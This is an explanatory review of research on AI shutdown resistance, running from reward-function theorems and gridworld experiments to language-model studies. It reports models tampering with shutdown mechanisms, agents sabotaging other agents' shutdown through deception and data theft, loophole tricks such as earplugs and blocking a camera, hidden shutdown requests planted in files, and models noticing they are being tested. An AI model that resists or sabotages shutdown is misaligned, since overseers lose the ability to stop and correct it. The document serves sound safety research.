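1. Take a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, and pick a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to.
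2. The agent would collect that state's reward many times but the shutdown reward only once. Since shutting down is still the best choice, the shutdown reward must be larger.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger one repeatedly by staying on, so shutting down is no longer the best choice.
4. The swap affects only states the agent did not visit in training, so the new reward function fits the training equally well.
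5. If there are n states to swap with, every reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that do not. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, it avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1).

The discount factor γ determines which states count. A state counts only if the agent can visit it soon enough and often enough that the discounted number of visits is more than 1. Suppose the agent could settle in any of ten places, the nearest one step away and the farthest ten steps away. With γ = 0.5, only the nearest place counts, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least half of the reward functions. With γ = 0.75, five places count and the proportion rises to at least 5/6. With γ = 0.9, all ten count and the proportion is at least 10/11.

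The argument builds on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, they had shown that optimal agents tend to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, such as shutdown, because entering one rules out every other option. Krakovna and Kramar add a link to training, but they proved a theorem and did not train an agent to see which reward function it would learn. *The Veto Variable* points out that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and applies the same caution to this theorem.

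Several other conditions limit what the theorem implies for toy environments. It assumes that rewards are never negative, but the off-switch level deducts a point at every step. It also assumes that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it knows from training. Finally, the shutdown state must be new to the agent, but an agent trained with a working stop button has been shut down many times. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to an agent that meets an unfamiliar form of shutdown than to one that meets the same button in a new grid.

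### The premise that carries the dispute

Thorstad rejects the premise that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If that were true, the agent would learn nothing from training about how to act in new states. Thorstad compares this to expecting a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes to have no idea whether to steal an albino snake. The person also shouldn't become less likely to walk away just because there are more bad things they could do to the snake. Thorstad argues that AI agents also learn general features of situations, so an agent trained to honour shutdown requests may recognise a new request.

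The disagreement is about this premise, since the swap is valid under Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions. Their conclusion could still hold even if the premise is false. Suppose that training makes a reward function that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its n counterparts. The chance that the agent shuts down is then w/(w + n). With ten counterparts, this is about 9% if w is 1, 50% if w is 10, and 90% if w is 90. Thorstad's reply therefore works only if training favours shutdown strongly, and more strongly in environments that offer more ways to stay on.

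CoinRun is evidence against both extremes. If the agent had learned a random reward function from the full set, we would have no reason to expect it to run to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere. It behaved predictably, as Thorstad's view suggests, because it had learned a general feature of its training levels, but that feature was the wrong one. An agent might likewise learn to stop when a red tile lights up rather than when a person asks it to. Nobody appears to have measured w for a trained agent with a shutdown button, although a small gridworld would be enough to estimate it.

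### When small changes are harmless

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves that acceptance of shutdown can survive a small enough change in the environment. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy scoring within ε of the best possible score reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy scoring within ε/2 of the best possible score reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average.

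The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent's policy is close to optimal for the new environment's rewards.
- The discount factor is the same in both environments.
- The two environments are close together on a measure that compares their rewards and what each action leads to.
- No other state in the new environment is nearly identical to shutdown.

The measure includes rewards, so the result covers small changes in point values. It does not cover changes in the discount factor, and it gives no general figure for how small a change must be for the result to hold.

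The shutdown POMDP from earlier shows why a margin helps. After a press, an agent with ten steps left and a penalty of 20 scores 0 for stopping and −10 for carrying on. If each step of work is worth 1.5 points instead of 1, carrying on scores −5, so stopping is still better. The best choice changes only when a step is worth more than 2 points. An agent that values stopping and carrying on equally has no margin. Some of its best policies never reach shutdown, so the theorem does not apply to it.

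The last condition excludes what the paper calls "playing dead". Suppose a change to the environment replaces the off state with a sleep state, where the agent has a tiny chance of waking at each step. The two states are almost identical on the paper's measure, because sleeping earns almost nothing and usually leads to more sleep. But the agent eventually wakes and carries on, and nearly optimal policies never reach a true shutdown.

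A second theorem covers an agent whose policy stays fixed while its environment changes slightly, such as a language model that is no longer learning. It limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall. The limit depends on a number λ, which is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time before shutting down. For an environment with one shutdown state, the limit is

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

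The bound multiplies the size of the change by 110 if λ is 0.9, which corresponds to roughly ten steps before shutdown, and by 10,100 if λ is 0.99, or roughly 100 steps. The guarantee is therefore almost a hundred times weaker for an agent that runs ten times longer. If the bound holds for a change of size 0.001, the probability of shutting down could fall by at most 11 percentage points when λ is 0.9. When λ is 0.99, the bound is above 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

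Both theorems are about whether the agent eventually shuts down. They don't require it to stop when asked, so it may resist for a while first. The paper notes that giving any agent a small chance of shutting down at every step would satisfy its definition of safety. With a 1% chance per step, an agent would run for 100 steps on average, whatever anyone asked it to do.

### Four kinds of change

The phrase "changed rewards" can refer to several experiments with different expected results.

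**Multiplying all rewards** by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal in a fixed environment, because every policy's score changes by the same factor. It can matter if a simulated human's error rate depends on the size of the payoffs, as in one version of the off-switch game. It can also affect training, since larger rewards may lead to larger updates.

Adding the same number to every reward, unlike rescaling, can change an agent's best choice when the agent can end its run early. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point for each of five steps of work, or 10 points for stopping at once, so it does best to stop. If the designer adds 2 points to every reward, working earns 15 points and stopping earns 12, so the agent does best to work.

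Changing one reward relative to another can reverse the agent's best choice, as it does in the car factory. For example, a designer might make a task ten times as valuable without changing the penalty for disobedience.

Lengthening the horizon means giving the agent more steps, a higher discount factor or both. Experimenters need to vary the two separately. In the shutdown POMDP with γ = 0.9, for example, extending the task from ten steps to a thousand might not be enough to give blocking shutdown a higher expected return than accepting it.

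Changing the point values after training, without retraining, has no effect on a fixed policy that cannot observe them, so it provides no information about how the agent responds to incentives. The change is informative if the agent can see the values, for example because the grid displays what each coin is worth, or if it uses them to plan.

None of the experiments described so far tests rescaling. The table shows what the most relevant ones did with the other three changes.

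| | One reward relative to another | Longer horizon | After training, without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman (planner) | Yes, seven values of one reward | No | No, the planner recalculated its actions each time |
| Hudson (trained gridworld agents) | Yes, two sizes of reward for accepting shutdown or an update | Partly, with training runs of up to 8 steps and test runs of 32 in the fruit environment | No |
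| Cullen and colleagues (fine-tuned language models) | Yes, the size of the gain from delaying shutdown | No | Yes, in the text of the scenarios |

Hudson trained separate agents for each reward, so the comparison shows how the reward used in training affects behavior, not how one trained agent responds when the reward changes. The test runs in the fruit environment were longer, but all the reported results are for 32 steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the time horizon. Cullen and colleagues come closest to testing a trained agent under changed incentives. Their DReST models paid for a later shutdown less often when the expected gain was small. This suggests that the size of the gain matters, but the scenarios also differed.

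The theorems cover some of what the experiments leave out. Thornley's second theorem concerns relative rewards and the third concerns patience. Krakovna and Kramar's argument also concerns the discount factor, as well as behaviour in states the agent did not visit in training. None of these results shows where a particular trained agent would change its behaviour.

### What an adequate test would vary and report

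A good test would start with a planner, which can quickly find the settings at which the best choice changes. Holtman's simulator ran all the simulations in the paper's figures in less than two seconds on one processor core. For the shutdown POMDP with a penalty of 30 and no discounting, the best choice changes from checking the button to blocking it at 15 steps of work. The experimenter could then train agents on both sides of that boundary, for example with 5, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 40 steps, and repeat this for several penalties and discount factors.

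The settings need to include some far from the 15-step boundary. Checking is worth 0.1 points more than blocking at 14 steps and 0.1 points less at 16. A learning agent may not detect such a small difference, so its behaviour may well change gradually around 15 steps. At 5 steps, checking is better by 1 point, and at 40 steps, blocking is better by 2.5. If agents behave the same way at both lengths, they are not following the environment's incentives.

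The experimenter should train one set of agents on a single setting each and another set on a mixture of settings. Agents in the second set should see the point values and the number of steps left. The experimenter should then test them on combinations held back from training, some between the training values and some beyond them. An agent trained on tasks of up to 20 steps might behave correctly on a 17-step task it hasn't seen before but unpredictably on a 40-step one.

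Held-out settings could also test Thorstad's disagreement with Krakovna and Kramar. The experimenter would train many agents to stop on request, then put them in unfamiliar rooms with a new kind of stop signal and between one and ten places to settle. If agents learn reward functions at random, at most half should shut down when there is one place to settle, and at most 1/11 when there are ten. If they have learned a general rule about requests, the number of places should make little difference. Changing the signal's appearance in stages would show how general the rule is. One room could also contain a sleep state, to see whether agents treat it as shutdown.

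Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds, because testing one agent for thousands of episodes reveals little about what another training run would produce. If one in five training runs produced an agent that blocks the button, an experimenter using five seeds would still see no failures about a third of the time. With 64 seeds, the number Hudson used in the shutdown gridworld, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 96% even if only 5% of runs failed.

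The results should give separate rates for checking, obeying, blocking and self-pressing at every setting, along with task performance and the spread across seeds. An average over all settings would hide where behaviour changes and how sharply, which is the most useful result. If the trained agents start blocking at about 15 steps, as the planner does, their acceptance depends on the point values, and a designer can predict when it will fail. If they start blocking at 8 steps, training has made them less reliable than we would expect from the incentives.

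If the agents still check and obey at 40 steps, they are accepting shutdown even though they no longer have an incentive to. This could be a stable habit, or they may not have discovered that blocking the button would increase their reward, much as Hudson's large-reward agents had probably not discovered the reward for shutting down. The experimenter could find out by continuing the training and forcing the agent to block the button in some episodes, so that it experiences the resulting reward.

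## Whether toy results say anything about larger agents

If an agent checks its shutdown button and obeys at every setting of a gridworld, the experimenter has learned how a small agent behaves in a small world. Some researchers think this reveals almost nothing about agents that write software or manage other programs. Experimenters now test shutdown on large language models too, so they can compare a few of the toy results with what larger agents do.

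### The case against toy evidence

A person can usually work out by hand what an agent will do in a gridworld of a few dozen squares. In the off-switch level, the best policy follows from two route lengths and one probability. Sceptics conclude that running the gridworld adds little, because describing the grid is enough to explain why an agent presses the button.

Skeptics think that small worlds leave out what a solution to the shutdown problem would need. A gridworld can show why an agent resists shutdown, but its agent can't receive detailed feedback from people or form a rich picture of what they want. These environments often model the human as a single error rate, like β in the off-switch game. If a formula that simple describes the human well enough, the environment is probably too simple to reveal much about real people. And if the desired behaviour is just to walk to the goal and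 leave the button alone, an agent that learns it has only solved an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

The button is another simplification, because a press reaches the agent already labelled, as a number in its input that changes from 0 to 1. A larger agent would have to distinguish a shutdown request from everything else it observes, and work out whether a person pressed the button or a rock fell on it. Holtman answers that engineers routinely get machines to recognise a stop signal, and can keep a system in the conditions where they tested it. That is a good answer for a factory robot, but it is harder to apply to an agent that people want to use in untested situations.

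Critics also object to the word "corrigible". Holtman proved that an agent meets six formal conditions, most of them taken from Soares and colleagues. To the critics, a corrigible agent defers to people because it recognises that its own goals may be faulty, and an agent can be indifferent to a button without doing so. Holtman replied that mathematicians often give an everyday word a narrower meaning, and that the proofs hold under stated assumptions. This defends the proofs but leaves open how a large agent would behave when those assumptions fail.

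### What a small experiment can still find out

The weakest part of this case is the claim that the outcome is obvious beforehand. We can calculate the best policy by hand, but training often produces a different one. In theory, Hudson's large-reward agents should have accepted shutdown in the gridworld, but they refused in at least three quarters of the runs. Cullen and colleagues' DReST agents were more useful than ordinary agents on new grids, which the team had not expected. Such experiments test whether an agent can learn an objective at all, which theorems about optimal play cannot show.

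Small worlds also make mistakes in theory easier to find. In Carey's game, a sign error makes the agent ignore the human, despite a plausible general argument that an uncertain agent will defer. Putting the weights in order shows that the condition fails well below Nayebi's suggested limit on patience, though the formula for that limit looks plausible. A single counterexample in a toy environment can show that a proof is wrong or covers less than people thought, although a toy example can't prove that a method is safe.

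The other advantage is that an experimenter can change one reward in a gridworld and keep everything else the same. Rewording a language model's instructions may change several things at once: how important the task appears to the model, who appears to be asking and whether the prompt looks like a test.

Defenders of toy experiments add that a method which fails in a gridworld will also fail in a larger world. Sceptics reply that a method might fail in a gridworld only because it depends on detailed human feedback, which a gridworld can't supply. The defenders are more convincing about utility indifference, Hudson's transformation and DReST, because a gridworld contains everything these methods use. The sceptics' objection is stronger for assistance, where the agent is supposed to learn what people want.

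### Lang's earplug experiment

Leon Lang's proposed experiment on agents that evade a shutdown alert is a good example of one whose outcome isn't obvious. The plan has three phases:

1. The agent explores a gridworld without any reward for its actions and learns to predict what they do. In some episodes it can put in earplugs, after which it never hears the alert.
2. The agent learns to do tasks for reward and to stay still whenever an alert sounds. It never has access to earplugs in this phase.
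3. The experimenter gives the agent a new task and access to earplugs.

The agent has never earned more reward by using earplugs, so it would have to combine what it learned in the first two phases. Lang suggests using MuZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment.

Lang makes each alert last several steps because the earplugs might not be worth putting in for a shorter one. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step of work and needs one step to put them in. If it expects at most one alert, lasting one step, the earplugs can save it no more than the point it loses by putting them in. If the alert lasts ten steps and has a 50% chance of sounding, they save 5 points on average.

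Lang also includes some episodes in which the agent has no goal. If the agent uses the earplugs only when it has a task to finish, the task is probably the reason. But the agent may ignore the earplugs altogether. Access to them didn't affect its reward in the second phase, so it may not have learned to consider them when judging how good a situation is.

No published experiment appears to have carried out this plan. *Exploring Language Model Behaviours for Shutdown Avoidance* instead gave GPT-4 a written scenario, with four variations, and collected ten responses to each. In the scenario, an alarm would immobilise the agent, an inspection might then shut it down, and earplugs would block the sound. Because GPT-4 was told all the rules, the scenario can test whether a model will use a loophole that someone has described, but not whether a trained agent will work one out from experience.

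A gridworld by Stuart Armstrong is closer in one respect. The agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the run. It can earn more reward by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing several others into the hole. *AI Risk Demos* points out that even a simple table-based agent with no model of its world could learn this trick, though it might take a very long time to find it by chance. Lang's agent can't practice for reward in this way, so its use of earplugs would be better evidence of planning.

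### Language models that interfere with a shutdown

The most direct evidence about larger agents comes from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), which reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Each model had a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism it could tamper with. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes tampered with the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite being instructed not to.

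That figure is the highest rate in the study. Rates varied greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which sets the general rules for a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers normally put the most important rules in the system prompt.

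BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication of Palisade Research's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported for the same condition. A gap of this size is not surprising with so few runs, and the replication confirms that the behaviour occurs.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the cause. The researchers built a similar environment in which a model requests maths problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut the model down. If the model follows its instruction to keep requesting problems, it is shut down before it can submit its answers. The researchers counted any response other than an immediate request as non-compliance, even if the model explored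 the environment first and then made the request.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs, so a score of 100% means the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that it was unclear to the models which instruction took priority, and that this environment offers little evidence of a drive to survive.

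The Google DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. When the Google DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, those prompts worked less well than the team's. A difference in wording that a person might hardly notice can therefore determine whether the model complies.

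### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* covers more varied tasks and newer models. Param Biyani and colleagues take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off partway, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the request's digital signature. Carrying on with the task also counts as failing to comply.

They tested seven models, each from a different company, with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents).

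In a second set of runs, the researchers removed the signature check, so that the request was just a line of text from an unknown source. Non-compliance rose for six of the seven models on each of the two benchmarks that they reran. They also hid shutdown requests inside files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent ought to ignore these. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench:

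| | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

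Without a signature check, it is sensible for an agent to refuse some shutdown requests, because otherwise anyone who can put text in front of it could stop it. Gemini complied with almost every genuine request but also with most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests but failed to comply with almost a quarter of the genuine ones. A test that measured only obedience would have ranked Gemini far above Fable 5.

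An agent that receives an unsigned request is in much the same position as the toy agent with the unreliable warning light. It has some evidence that people want it to stop, and it has to weigh the risk of missing a real request against the risk of stopping for a false one. Checking the signature is like walking to the button, except that it takes only one reply. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for not complying was that the request looked suspicious, yet few of these responses used the check. Most of them came from Qwen.

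Doubt about whether a request is genuine can't explain all the failures, though. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the request's signature. Some models put the task first, and others kept going to submit work that was nearly done. In one case, Kimi received a warning that the token budget was almost used up and an order to stop, and it treated this as a reason to hurry. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason.

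The low rates in *ShutdownMod* don't show that newer models have stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a mechanism to sabotage and reported their highest rate across models and prompts, while Biyani and colleagues averaged over many responses to a request. *ShutdownMod* also blocks the model's task commands and records only its reply, so a model that agrees to stop doesn't have to follow through.

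The models may also have recognised the tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the chance that a transcript was an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 95% or more for both benchmarks and 79% for SWE-chat. In the Google DeepMind environment, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A small gridworld agent has no concept of a test, so toy experiments don't have this problem.

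### Agents that protect each other

Other research examines whether a model will interfere with another model's shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models used deception, data theft and sabotage to keep other models running. The researchers called this "peer preservation".

A larger study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed in September 2026. According to Financial Express, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models. Agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of the control runs. They did so more often when more agents were involved and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit ban reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

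etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers told the agents only to explore their environment, so that an unfinished task could not be the cause of the sabotage. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost stopped the sabotage. Presenting shutdown as routine and making the other agent a stranger each reduced it considerably.

The toy models would lead us to expect the opposite. An agent with no reward at stake should have no reason to interfere, and Lang predicted that an agent without a goal would leave the earplugs alone. The models may have treated the shutdown as the problem they were meant to deal with because it was the most noticeable thing in an otherwise empty assignment. That would fit the effect of an unrelated task, but it doesn't explain why they sabotaged a stranger's shutdown less often.

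The sabotage doesn't confirm Agrawal and colleagues' result about agents that defer alone but not together. That result depends on how one agent's project affects the other's payoff, and the agents in the September study had no such payoffs.

### Whether the causes are the same

In a toy environment, resistance comes from the reward, so the experimenter can change a number and see the behaviour change, as Holtman did with the electric cars. Experimenters working with finished language models change the instructions instead. In its experiment, Google DeepMind added a sentence specifying which of two instructions Gemini should prioritise, without offering a reward for complying.

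Toy agents and larger agents both face a conflict between finishing a task and obeying a request to stop. A toy agent with no work left loses nothing by shutting down, and all three models that Google DeepMind tested complied with shutdown once they had submitted their answers. This is the closest match between the theory of toy agents and the behaviour of larger ones.

The toy environment matches larger agents less well on the effect of time. In the shutdown POMDP, an agent has less reason to resist as it gets closer to the end of its work. On SWE-bench, non-compliance instead rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. A toy agent rewarded only for finishing would have more reason to resist near the end. If finishing earns 10 points and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it is worth about 3.5 points from ten steps away and 9 points from one step away. But on Terminal-Bench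 the rate peaked in the middle and then fell, so neither reward fits both sets of results.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the conflict. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that the models tried to stay on because staying on helps with the task, as the theory predicts. In this reader's view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A commenter replied that the results can be explained by a model protecting one particular task, without assuming that training has made it protective of itself in general.

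The toy models suggest that resistance to shutdown doesn't require a general wish to survive. An agent that protects whatever task it has been given will resist in many situations. But the experiment can't show how strong this tendency would be in a more capable model or after longer training.

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show its motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports an attempt to make a small language model accept shutdown by altering its internal activity while it runs. The model chooses between two answers, KEEP and STOP, and the paper warns that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive to preserve itself. The same is true of a gridworld agent that walks to a button, although there the experimenter at least knows what reward the agent received.

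### Which toy results have a counterpart

The table lists the main toy results beside the closest test on language models. "None" means that no published test appears to exist.

| Toy result | Closest test on language models |
|---|---|
| An agent resists when stopping would leave its task unfinished | Tested by Schlatter and colleagues, and by Google DeepMind with and without the conflict |
| An agent gives up more to avoid shutdown when it has more to gain | Partly tested by Cullen and colleagues, in written scenarios |
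| Training an agent to vary its run length makes it less willing to pay for more time | Tested by Cullen and colleagues, who found a drop of 5 to 20 percentage points |
| An agent obeys requests but tries to stop people from making them | Not covered by *ShutdownMod* |
| An agent avoids finding out about a request | Only scenarios that describe the loophole, as in the GPT-4 test |
| Agents that defer alone stop deferring together | Related behaviour in the September 2026 study, but with no payoffs |
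| Too large a reward for shutdown makes an agent seek it | None |
| A more patient agent gives up more to avoid shutdown | None |
| Uncertainty about what people want makes an agent defer | None |

Some of the gaps are hard to fill. A finished language model, for example, has no discount factor that an experimenter can adjust, so someone would have to train several copies with different discount factors and compare them. Krakovna and Kramar ask for further work on whether their assumptions hold, including the assumption that training gives an agent a goal at all.

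Other gaps would take less work to close. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score on *ShutdownMod* if it talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown. They suggest letting the agent influence whether and when the request is sent, as Holtman's planner could in the car factory. An experimenter could describe that factory in a written assignment for a language model, vary the value of an electric car, and see whether the model starts and stops lobbying at the same values as the planner.
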